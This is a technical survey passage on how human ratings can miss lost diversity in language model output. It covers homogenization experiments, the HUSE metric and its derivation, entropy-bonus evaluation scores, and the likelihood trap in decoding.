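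Later work suggests that a classifier's success is not a reliable measure of lost diversity. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated versions of 2,000 texts with a small Llama model under 37 sampling settings. They scored detectors by how often they rated a machine text as more machine-like than a human one, where 0.5 is chance. Small changes in the settings took some detectors from nearly 1 to 0.01, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Many detectors assume that human writing is less predictable than a machine's, which can be false at high temperatures. The study covers detectors and the variety of words within texts, so it doesn't show whether human ratings miss or reward collapse.

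### Better stories that resemble each other

Ratings can also rise while diversity falls when people do the writing and a model only supplies ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered help.

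Stories by writers who could get one idea were rated 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and stories by writers who could get five ideas were rated 8.1% higher. Ratings of usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story seemed, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher, respectively. The weaker writers benefited most, while those who had done well on a separate creativity test gained little.

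Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was in meaning to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both increases were small, about a tenth of the range between the most and least typical stories by people working alone. The stories were also closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers did not move far from the ideas they were given.

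The novelty rating combined questions about how novel, original and rare a story was, and it rose as the stories became more alike. Raters read only six stories, not the whole collection, so they missed the convergence even when asked about rarity. The result doesn't show that similarity raised the ratings, because writers with access to five ideas got better ratings than those with access to one, and their stories were slightly less alike. The best reading is that quality and diversity changed independently. The experiment also measured variation among writers who shared a tool and chose what to do with each idea, so it doesn't test one model's repeated answers.

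*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), a review of this pattern, cites other work that found similar convergence. In work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, each human essay added two to eight times as much to the diversity of the collection as a GPT-4 essay did. In an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, ideas that people developed with ChatGPT were more similar to each other than ideas from people alone.

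AI assistance doesn't always make people's stories more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment using 300 plots from ten AI personas. Stories based on these plots were about as varied as stories by people working alone. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users, which makes it risky to generalize from any one of them.

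Even a small increase in similarity can matter when many people use the same model. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, write Δ for the amount by which two model outputs are more similar, on average, than two human ones. They then treat Δ as the risk that one other user's work clashes with yours. If X other people use the model independently, the chance of at least one clash is

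1 − e^(−XΔ).

With Δ = 0.01, this is about 1% for one other user and 63% for a hundred. Treating a similarity score as a probability is a strong simplification, but the formula shows why a loss of diversity that can't be seen in one story can be large across a market.

Azad and Baten also compared 50 outputs per task from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. All three models' outputs were less varied than the human ones on all three kinds of task, although raising the temperature or assigning different personalities could narrow the gap. The comparison measured diversity but not quality, so it does not show whether raters would have noticed the difference.

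### Studies with only half the evidence

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT for *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), using ten different wordings of the request and a new conversation each time. More than 90% of the jokes were versions of the same 25, and the four most common made up about half the total. The most frequent, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times.

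The published counts imply that two jokes picked at random from the collection would match at least 7% of the time, about as often as if the model had only 14 jokes and told each equally often. Training on human preferences may have contributed to this repetition, since other researchers have measured lower diversity after such training, but this experiment did not include an earlier version of the model for comparison.

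Jentzsch and Kersting didn't collect ratings, so their study shows repetition but not how raters respond to it. Their examples suggest that someone scoring jokes one at a time would probably have preferred the repeated ones. The 25 common jokes were all existing puns that work, while some of the rarer ones were botched combinations, such as one about a man who puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly.

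In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) simulated a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while its output diversity fell 6.5-fold. The simulation generated five weekly batches of 100 outputs, drawing from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites the result as "empirical data", but it isn't direct evidence that ratings can miss a loss of diversity, because Pandey held accuracy steady.

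The fall in diversity was also part of the design. Pandey's diversity score is the number of categories in use divided by the number of outputs, so it had to drop from 20/100 to 3/100, which is closer to 6.7-fold. The simulation illustrates how a blind spot could look on a monitoring screen, but it can't show that ratings miss or reward collapse, or even that quality and diversity moved separately in a real system. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system that began to show people repetitive content while its accuracy measures looked healthy. Finding the problem took one to two weeks and a deliberate check of diversity. This case is closer to evidence, but Pandey gives no before-and-after measurements of diversity, and the system recommended content instead of writing it.

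The simulation is more useful as a warning about diversity scores. Pandey also tracked entropy, divided by its maximum possible value to give a score between 0 and 1. This score was 0.965 in the first week and 0.973 in the fourth, when 12 of the 20 categories were gone. The reported values fit a calculation that uses the maximum for only the categories still in use, which gives eight evenly used categories the same score as 20. In the last week, three categories were left and one received 60% of the outputs, but the score was still 0.867. Dividing by the maximum for all 20 categories would have given about 0.32.

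## HUSE: combining human ratings with model probabilities

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) combines human ratings of individual texts with the model's probabilities, which raters don't see. Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as one score for both quality and diversity. Researchers who measured the two separately had no common scale for comparing a gain in one with a loss in the other.

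### The ideal score

Pick a prompt x and flip a fair coin. On heads, draw an answer y from the reference distribution, which usually means taking an answer that a person wrote. On tails, draw y from the model. A classifier sees x and y and guesses where y came from. The ideal score, L*, is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier:

L* = 2 × min P(f(x, y) is wrong),

where the minimum is over all classifiers f. If the model matches the reference distribution exactly, even the best classifier is wrong half the time, so L* is 1. If the model and the reference never give the same answer, the best classifier is always right, and L* is 0.

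Both kinds of fault lower the score. The classifier can tell that gibberish came from the model and that answers the model never gives came from people. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference could be a group of experts rather than the average writer.

The ideal score equals one minus a standard measure of distance between distributions. For a fixed prompt, write p_ref(y) and p_model(y) for the probabilities that the reference and the model give the answer y. The best classifier always guesses the source that is more likely to give y, so it is wrong whenever the less likely source produced it. Each source supplies half the texts, which makes the error rate ½ Σ min(p_ref(y), p_model(y)). Doubling it gives

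L* = Σ min(p_ref(y), p_model(y)).

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one,

L* = 1 − ½ Σ |p_ref(y) − p_model(y)|.

The subtracted term is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With many prompts, both sides become averages over prompts. The paper's appendix includes the factor of one half, but a footnote in the main text leaves it out. Without that factor, two distributions with no overlap would have an ideal score of −1.

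If people use all ten good answers to the earlier prompt equally often, the smaller probability for a collapsed model is 0.1 for the answer it always gives and 0 for the other nine, so L* is 0.1. The distance formula gives the same result, since ½ × (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.9 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The varied model has an ideal score of 1.

### Why two numbers per text are enough

Nobody can build the best possible classifier directly. Hashimoto and colleagues considered neural networks trained to tell human sentences from machine ones too unreliable for evaluation. Sentences vary in so many ways that telling the two sources apart may be nearly as hard as writing well.

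Bayes' rule offers a way around this. Because each source supplies half the texts, the probability that a given text came from the reference is

P(reference | x, y) = p_ref(y | x) / (p_ref(y | x) + p_model(y | x)).

This is above one half exactly when p_ref(y | x) is larger than p_model(y | x), so the best classifier only has to compare these two probabilities. Wording, grammar and subject matter affect its prediction only through them, so a classifier given the two probabilities without the text can make the same predictions as one given both.

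Logarithms of the two probabilities work just as well, because anyone can convert them back. Imperfect substitutes can also work. Suppose that after seeing the substitutes, we still have I bits of uncertainty about what the best classifier would guess. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the score we get is then at least L* and at most

L* + 2(1 − 2^(−I)).

If I is zero, the score is exact. If I is 0.1 bits, the score is at most about 0.13 too high.

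### Typicality ratings in place of reference probabilities

We can calculate p_model from the language model, but we don't know p_ref, the probability that a person would write exactly this sentence in reply to this prompt. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced p_ref with the average of 20 typicality ratings per sentence from Mechanical Turk workers.

The survey asked workers how typical a sentence was rather than how good it was. The top option was "very typical", explained as "You expect to see this all the time." Lower options covered sentences that would be correct only in a very specific setting, and the bottom option covered invalid ones. A good but unusual headline should therefore get a middling or low rating, which is necessary if the rating is to stand in for a probability. The survey also told workers to consider grammar, relevance and factual accuracy, so errors lower the rating too.

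The researchers checked the substitution on Reddit comments, where they could count how often a sentence really occurred. The comments are short and numerous, so some sentences appear very often and others hardly ever. Average typicality ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's frequency. This is strong support for using the substitution on short, familiar remarks, but weaker support for using it on longer texts, which almost never appear twice and so have no useful frequency to compare with the ratings.

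Workers earned a dollar for rating 25 sentences, so the 4,000 ratings needed to score 200 sentences cost about $160 before Amazon's fees. On inspection, up to a fifth of the responses looked poor, but the errors didn't seem to depend on the sentence, so averaging the ratings removed much of their effect.

The numbering of the rating scale is unclear. The body of the paper describes it as 1 to 5 and the appendix as 0 to 5. One published example headline has an average rating of 5.3, which is impossible on either scale. The inconsistency doesn't affect HUSE, because the method rescales the ratings before using them.

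HUSE uses the logarithm of the model's probability for a sentence, divided by the sentence's length. Dividing removes most of the effect of length, and Hashimoto and colleagues chose to do it because it gave lower scores than not dividing. A lower score is closer to L*, since leaving out information can only push a score above L*.

### Calculating HUSE

The procedure for one model and one sampling method is as follows:

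1. Choose 100 prompts, and collect one human sentence and one model sentence for each.
2. For each of the 200 sentences, calculate the length-adjusted log-probability and the average typicality rating.
3. Rescale the two numbers so that each has a variance of one across the 200 sentences.
4. Set one sentence aside, find the 16 others whose two numbers are closest to its own, and guess that it has the same source as most of them.
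5. Repeat this for every sentence, and double the share of wrong guesses.

Step 4 is a nearest-neighbor classifier. Setting the sentence aside keeps its own label from influencing the prediction. With 200 sentences, each mistake adds 0.01 to the score, so a HUSE of 0.53 means 53 mistakes.

A nearest-neighbor classifier works here because HUSE represents each sentence by just two numbers, the model's probability and the typicality score from human raters. It would fail on raw sentences, since almost no two are close to each other. When Hashimoto and colleagues recalculated HUSE from subsets of their data, 50 test examples were often enough. Ten raters per sentence were enough for story endings, where the model's sentences were easy to spot, but summarization needed at least 20.

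### Separating quality from diversity

HUSE-Q, the quality part, comes from the same procedure with the typicality rating alone. Any further mistakes that the classifier avoids when it also sees the model's probabilities must come from something raters can't detect, and Hashimoto and colleagues attribute them to a lack of diversity. They define the diversity part as

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

Rearranging gives (1 − HUSE-Q) + (1 − HUSE-D) = 1 − HUSE, so the total shortfall from a perfect score is the sum of the quality and diversity shortfalls.

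For the collapsed model, suppose raters find all ten answers equally typical. The ratings contain no information about the source, so a classifier that uses only ratings is wrong half the time, and HUSE-Q is 1. With the model's probabilities added, the classifier can match the fully informed judge in the human-or-machine test, who was wrong about only 5% of all texts. HUSE is therefore 0.1, the same as the ideal score, and HUSE-D is 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1. The varied model scores 1 on all three measures.

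HUSE-D reflects only the part of the HUSE shortfall that poor quality doesn't account for. Suppose the collapsed model gives its one good answer half the time and gibberish the other half. Raters can spot the gibberish, so HUSE-Q falls to 0.5. HUSE stays at 0.1, so HUSE-D rises to 0.6, although the model has gained no good answers. Since HUSE can't be negative, HUSE-D is never below 1 − HUSE-Q, so a model with terrible ratings automatically gets a high HUSE-D.

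### Why a low score means more than a high one

With perfect classifiers and unlimited data, the three scores always fall in the same order:

HUSE-Q ≥ HUSE ≥ L*.

The best classifier can't do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever was added. HUSE uses everything that HUSE-Q uses, plus the model's probabilities, and the ideal classifier has all the information there is.

Apart from sampling error, a low HUSE therefore proves that the model's text differs from the reference text. This holds even if the crowdworkers were careless, because bad ratings make the two harder to classify and raise the score. A high HUSE doesn't prove that a model is good, because the classifier may have lacked the information needed to tell them apart.

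For example, suppose people answer a question with A 70% of the time and with B, C and D 10% of the time each. A model gives A and B 40% each, and C and D 10% each, so it badly overuses B. If raters find all four answers equally typical, the classifier has only the model's probabilities to use. Answers with model probability 0.4 (A and B) make up 80% of both the people's answers and the model's. The classifier can therefore do no better than chance, and HUSE is a perfect 1, although the ideal score is 0.7. The classifier could detect the difference if raters noticed that A is much more typical than B.

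### Results on four tasks

Hashimoto and colleagues tested HUSE on single sentences from four tasks:

- Summarization: writing a headline for a news story, with a model pre-trained on part of a collection of 3.8 million stories and headlines.
- Story generation: writing the last sentence of a very short story.
- Chit-chat dialogue: replying to a Reddit comment, with a model trained on 37.3 million pairs of comments and replies.
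- Language modeling: writing a sentence of news text without a prompt.

Hashimoto et al. sampled from every model at temperature 1.0, and also sampled from the summarization and dialogue models at 0.7. For stories, they also tried a retrieval system, which finds the most relevant sentence in the training data and returns it unchanged. They left out beam search because its output varied so little that its HUSE was close to zero.

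| Task and method | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarization, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story generation, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story generation, retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Language modeling, temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

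The published table gives 1.02 for the language model's HUSE-D, but the formula gives 0.98.

In summarization, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised HUSE-Q from 0.58 to 0.92, but HUSE-D fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26. The headlines had become easier to tell from human ones for anyone who could see the model's probabilities. A researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that they were almost indistinguishable from human ones.

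Dialogue showed the same pattern, but less strongly. HUSE-Q rose from 0.56 to 0.92 while HUSE-D fell from 1.00 to 0.57. HUSE fell from 0.56 to 0.49, but with 200 sentences the sampling error on each score is roughly 0.07, so that drop could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the large gain in ratings brought no measurable gain in overall similarity to human replies.

Neither generation nor retrieval worked for stories. When the generation model sampled at temperature 1.0, the classifier identified the source of about 93% of the sentences from ratings alone. The retrieval system got better ratings because its sentences were real story endings. But once the classifier also had the model's probabilities, it made no mistakes, because retrieval returns one fixed sentence for each story and people almost never write exactly that ending. The language model did best by far, since the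 classifier was wrong about 43% of its sentences even with both ratings and probabilities.

Hashimoto and colleagues also plotted each sentence by its typicality and its model probability. For headlines at temperature 1.0, the boundary between the "human" and "model" regions was nearly flat, which means typicality accounted for most of the separation. At 0.9 and 0.7, the boundary became diagonal. The model's headlines and the human ones overlapped in typicality, but the model gave its own headlines noticeably higher probabilities.

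A lower temperature doesn't always lower HUSE. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) applied the score to GPT-2 passages of up to 200 tokens, with 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per sampling method. HUSE was 0.67 at temperature 1.0 and 0.79 at 0.9. Text sampled at 1.0 was also much less predictable to GPT-2 than human text was, a sign that the model was choosing too many unlikely words. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 probably removed more errors than good variety, although the difference is small and may be partly due to chance. HUSE fell to 0.19 when sampling was limited to the 40 most probable tokens, and to 0.08 when the temperature was also lowered to 0.7. These two tests used a slightly softened version of top-k sampling, because any method that rules tokens out completely scores almost zero on HUSE.

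### One headline the model would not have written

In early 2006, the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed Tom Donahoe, their president and general manager. The human-written headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office." The summarization model wrote that the Bills had sacked someone "as president GM and general manager", which repeats a job title, and put a placeholder where the name should have been. Raters gave both headlines an average of 4.3.

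The model assigned a log-probability of −0.9 to its own headline and −5.1 to the human one. If these figures are averages per word, as they appear to be, the model gave each word of its own headline a typical probability of about 41%, and each word of the human headline about 0.6%. Hashimoto and colleagues traced the gap to "front office", an unusual way to refer to a president and general manager. The model hardly ever used the phrase, and fixing this would require it to learn subtler paraphrases.

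Even a perfect model would assign low probability to some human headlines, so one improbable human headline isn't evidence of a fault by itself. But a perfect model would also generate equally improbable headlines as often as people write them. The classifier detects the fault because the headlines with low model probabilities and good ratings come mostly from people.

Errors appear in a different part of the chart. For a story about vaccines against rotavirus, the model wrote that they "were effective against go-it-alone study says". Raters gave this 2.6 and the human headline 4.3, so the rating alone is enough to detect the error. The model succeeded with a headline about Andre Agassi's withdrawal from the Australian Open. Its version and the human one both had high ratings and high probabilities, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

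HUSE measures similarity to the reference, so it can also penalize a model that writes better than people do. In an earlier draft, Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a news story about the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon's emergency surgery. Raters gave the model's headline 4.9 and the human one, "timeline of sharon era", only 2.9. The researchers point out that matching human writing isn't always the goal. A reader may need only one good translation, and a storyteller might want to surpass the average writer.

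### A model that copies its training data

Suppose a model has stored a million human sentences and returns one at random each time. Raters see only human writing, so HUSE-Q is close to 1. Hashimoto and colleagues used this copying as their main example of a fault that human evaluation misses.

The model gives each stored sentence a probability of one in a million and every other sentence zero. Suppose 5% of the new human sentences in the test also appear word for word in the stored collection. A classifier can label every stored sentence "model" and everything else "human". It mislabels only that 5% of the human sentences, or 2.5% of all texts, so HUSE and HUSE-D are both about 0.05. In practice, very small numbers have to replace the zeros, because the logarithm of zero isn't finite.

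This copier is not a collapsed model, because its collision probability, the chance that two of its outputs match, is only one in a million. But it cannot write any of the countless other sentences that people write. HUSE-D therefore measures how much of the reference distribution a model covers, which is a broader property than variation between repeated answers. The two properties are more closely related when the model is given a prompt. For example, the retrieval system for stories is also a copier, and it gives the same ending every time it gets the same prompt.

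Theis and colleagues had described the same fault in image models. A lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but assigns low likelihood to new ones. Measuring perplexity on new human text would likewise detect a language model that copies its training text.

Copying can also be partial. In their earlier draft, Hashimoto and colleagues trained some models for three times as long as was best for predicting new text, which pushed them to memorize. This was the best method they found for story endings, but it still gained quality by losing diversity.

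### When human ratings were enough

Hashimoto and colleagues found that sampling directly from a model, at temperature 1.0, was "always diverse" in their tests. They concluded that human evaluation is appropriate for systems that generate text this way, but may miss a loss of diversity in systems that use methods such as beam search.

The table mostly supports them. HUSE-D at temperature 1.0 was 0.95 for summarization, 1.00 for dialogue and 0.98 for language modeling. The 0.91 for stories is weak evidence, because HUSE-D could not have been below 0.85 with a HUSE-Q of 0.15.

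The earlier draft is more precise because it limits the conclusion to systems "trained to maximize log-likelihood and generate via sampling". The training matters because its penalty for each human text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that text. Perplexity is based on the same quantity, and both rise far more when the model misses answers than when it occasionally produces nonsense. A model trained this way therefore tends to produce bad text, which raters can see, rather than leave good text out.

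Theis and colleagues showed this tendency in a toy example by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data that formed several clusters. Maximizing likelihood stretched the distribution over all the clusters and the empty space between them. Under two other training criteria, the distribution fitted one cluster well but did not cover the rest of the data.

There is also a mathematical guarantee. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared a model's collision probability, C(p_model), with that of the distribution it is learning, C(p_ref). Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_ref to p_model, which is how far the model's average penalty on human text is above the lowest possible value. Then

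|C(p_ref) − C(p_model)| ≤ √D.

The proof has three steps. First, a match between two independent answers is an event, so its probability differs between two distributions over pairs of answers by at most their total variation distance. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the divergence between them. Third, the divergence for pairs of independent answers is twice the divergence for single answers, so the probability of a match differs by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

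If people use ten answers equally often and D is 0.01, the model's collision probability is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the model is at least as varied as one with five equally likely answers. Likelihood training reduces D, so with enough data and a capable model it moves the collision probability toward the human level.

The guarantee is weak for long texts because D is the total for a whole answer. An excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out. The guarantee therefore does not cover the model that nearly always repeats one excellent essay. Hashimoto and colleagues tested only single sentences, where the excess adds up over fewer tokens.

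"Always diverse" is also slightly too strong for more recent models. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared text sampled directly from three families of open models (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo) with the models' own training data. They gave the models openings of three to five tokens and looked at the next two to four. The effective number of different continuations was 8% to 12% lower than in the training data. When the models always chose the most probable token, it was 31% to 35% lower. Direct sampling preserved most of the variety, at least in these short continuations.

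A bigger problem is that likelihood training preserves the variety of whatever text it uses. Most current chatbots go through supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same likelihood objective to a chosen set of example answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on real survey responses. Three of the four started with collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough data all four came close to the human level.

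The same method reduces diversity when the examples are narrow. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the model Olmo 3 through its training stages. One version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Another version started from this narrowed model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which reduced the loss to 38%. The measurements were taken at a temperature of 0.6, which explains little of the loss, since the base model was only 11% less diverse at that setting than at its recommended one.

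Both versions then went through further training, including on preferences between pairs of answers. On creative writing prompts, an LLM judge preferred the finished models to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but their diversity was 63% lower. Hashimoto and colleagues' reason for trusting human ratings doesn't apply to models like these, even when someone samples from them directly.

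## Adding entropy to the average human rating

HUSE needs human-written texts for comparison, and it can mark a model down for writing better than people do. A score proposed by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, needs no reference texts. It adds a bonus for entropy to the mean human rating:

G(p) = Q(p) + λH(p).

Q(p) is the mean rating, H(p) is the entropy of the model's output distribution, and λ sets how many rating points one unit of entropy is worth.

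To estimate G, an evaluator samples outputs from the model, has people rate each output y, and looks up the probability p(y) that the model assigned to it. The average of s(y) − λ log p(y) over the sample is an unbiased estimate of G. Raters still read one text at a time, but the model's probabilities show how often it would produce each text. Paninski's proof that no fixed number of draws gives an unbiased estimate of entropy applies only to evaluators who can't see these probabilities.

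### Why the bonus rules out collapse

If λ = 0.1 and ten good answers are all rated 4.5, the collapsed model still scores 4.5, while the varied model, which has an entropy of 2.30, scores 4.73.

Now suppose raters give one answer 4.8. A collapsed model that always gives this answer scores 4.8, and a model that spreads its answers evenly scores 4.53 + 0.23 = 4.76. Neither score is the best possible. If the collapsed model moves 1% of its probability to another answer, its mean rating falls by 0.003, but its entropy rises by 0.056, which adds 0.0056 to its score. A small enough move raises the score whenever λ is above zero, because moving a share ε lowers the mean rating in proportion to ε but adds roughly λε log(1/ε), and the logarithm grows without limit as ε shrinks.

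To find the best distribution for a finite list of answers, let Z be the sum of exp(s(y)/λ) over all of them, and define

p*(y) = exp(s(y)/λ) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives s(y) = λ log p*(y) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

G(p) = λ log Z − λ D(p‖p*),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimum. In the example, it gives the favorite 69% of the probability and each of the others 3.4%, for a score of 4.84. (Training with a KL penalty has a similar optimum, except that the starting model's probabilities also multiply each term.)

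### When nonsense wins

The formula depends only on ratings, so every possible string gets some probability, including terrible strings. Suppose a prompt has ten good answers rated 5 and a million nonsense strings rated 1. In the best distribution, each good answer is exp(4/λ) times as likely as each nonsense string, but there are 100,000 times as many nonsense strings. The two groups have equal total probability when exp(4/λ) = 100,000, so λ ≈ 0.35.

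| λ | Share of nonsense in the best distribution | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 4.44 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 1.12 |

There are far more than a million possible nonsense strings. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁵ possible texts of 30 tokens. Even if 10⁴⁰ of them were good, the model with the highest combined score would produce mostly nonsense once λ exceeded about 0.015, and this threshold falls as texts get longer.

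The problem also appears in training on mathematics problems, where developers sometimes add an entropy bonus to the reward to keep the model trying different approaches. The reward is usually for a correct answer, not a human rating, but the arithmetic is much the same. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved a limit on how much reward the model can lose because of the bonus. Apart from a term for imperfect training, the limit is λ, the weight on the bonus, times the logarithm of the ratio of possible responses to best ones. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only a few were.

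Longer answers are more likely to contain an invalid token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being invalid, about 97% of 32-token answers contain no invalid token, but only 60% of 512-token answers and under 2% of 4,096-token ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, trained a small Qwen model to combine given numbers into a target number. The largest entropy bonus they tried lowered accuracy by 30 points when answers were limited to 32 tokens. With a 512-token limit, it lowered accuracy from 64.1% to zero.

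Both papers propose counting entropy only among tokens that the model already gives a reasonable probability. In the example, this would remove the million nonsense strings from the list. The method works as long as the model gives good continuations a higher probability than bad ones, but it doesn't reward the model for recovering good answers whose probability has fallen close to zero.

### Who chooses λ

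Zhang and colleagues say that λ depends on the task. They suggest large values for open-ended dialogue and small ones, possibly zero, for translation and summarization, but they give no rule for choosing a value. The choice can change which model scores higher. For example, if model A has a mean rating of 4.5 and an entropy of 20, and model B has a mean rating of 4.0 and an entropy of 40, A scores higher when λ is below 0.025 and B scores higher when it is above.

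A value of λ that suits one evaluation may be wrong for another. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 differ by at most four points however long the texts are, while entropy usually grows with length. A λ chosen for headlines could therefore make the ratings almost irrelevant in an evaluation of essays.

Training is also sensitive to the choice of λ. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made a Qwen model's entropy explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. Shen found that even a value that worked early in training could fail later, and proposed adjusting λ automatically to keep entropy within a range that someone still has to choose.

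An evaluator can avoid choosing λ by comparing two models at the same entropy. The bonus is then equal for both, so the model with the higher mean rating has the higher total score for any λ.

### Variety that people would not produce

Since G uses no reference texts, a model can score higher on it than human writers. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage over HUSE, because people make mistakes that a perfect model shouldn't copy.

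Adding entropy has the disadvantage of rewarding any variety, so ten wordings of one riddle count as much as ten different riddles. HUSE heavily penalizes the copier with a million stored human sentences, but it scores well here because its ratings are excellent and its entropy is about 13.8. The score is also unsuitable for simulated surveys. If 70% of people answer "yes" to a question and 30% answer "no", and raters find both replies equally believable, a 50–50 split maximizes G for every positive λ.

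### The 2020 crowdworker study

Zhang and colleagues compared decoding methods at equal entropy. A decoding method is a rule for picking tokens from a model's probabilities. The researchers tested temperature, top-k, nucleus sampling and their own new method, selective sampling, at five settings each. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and never trained on human preferences, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The model read the first 20 words of 48 articles and continued each for exactly 30 tokens.

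Crowdworkers saw five continuations of the same opening and gave each a label from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The paper gives the number of workers as 146 in the main text and 136 in the appendix. It reports over 38,000 ratings on almost 10,000 samples, but the workers gave only 9,650 labels across 1,930 tasks. The researchers turned each set of five labels into 20 pairwise preferences by counting every pair in both directions.

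Workers often disagreed in their preferences. Their agreement was about 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking of the methods was more stable, since a repeat with a second group of workers gave consistent results.

Sampling directly from the model gave the highest entropy and the worst ratings, and ratings tended to improve as entropy fell. At equal entropy, the three established methods got similar ratings over much of the range. They differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling was rated highest, followed by top-k and then temperature. Selective sampling did worse than all three.

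In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) apply the same idea to diffusion language models, using generative perplexity instead of human ratings. Small changes in temperature reversed the ranking of three models, although their entropies stayed within about 0.3 of each other. The researchers recommend plotting each model's results over a range of temperatures. Even then, Duo did best when the models were compared at the entropy of human text, and CANDI did best when they were compared at the perplexity of human text. But this entropy measures the variety of words within each text, so it has the weakness that Franca and Tong showed with their fixed string.

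### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues also asked workers to rate 100 continuations with a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell as it rose further. For a text of 30 tokens, a log-probability of −58 means a typical probability of about 14% per token.

One opening described the Atlanta Falcons' unbeaten start to a football season. A continuation with a log-probability of −14 soon repeated the opening verbatim, while one at −74 moved on sensibly to a player. For an opening about a company's phone menu, the continuation at −23 was repetitive, the one at −86 was reasonable, and the one at −229 turned into garbled names. Earlier researchers had noticed that the most likely texts were often bad. Zhang and colleagues named this the likelihood trap and measured ratings across the whole range of likelihoods.

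The exact turning point is not very reliable, because it comes from only 100 texts and the range of likelihoods differs between prompts. A cutoff at −58 would remove almost none of the samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a biased coin to help explain why the most likely text is so strange. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a normal run has around ten tails. Human writing also regularly includes unexpected words, so a text in which every word is the expected one is unusual. Repetition is an easy way to produce such a text, because a model can readily predict a phrase it has just seen.

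In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that good text has a negative log-probability close to the model's entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the model's own samples. They collected human ratings of stories and summaries produced with several decoding methods. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than other texts, and the worst-ranked texts were mostly too predictable.

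### Using likelihood in place of ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so a developer might use the model's log-probability for a text as its quality score. Putting log p_model(y) into the formula for the best distribution gives

p*(y) ∝ p_model(y)^(1/λ).

This is sampling at temperature λ, applied to whole texts instead of one token at a time. With λ = 1, it reproduces the model's distribution. As λ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely text, so the outputs lose their diversity.

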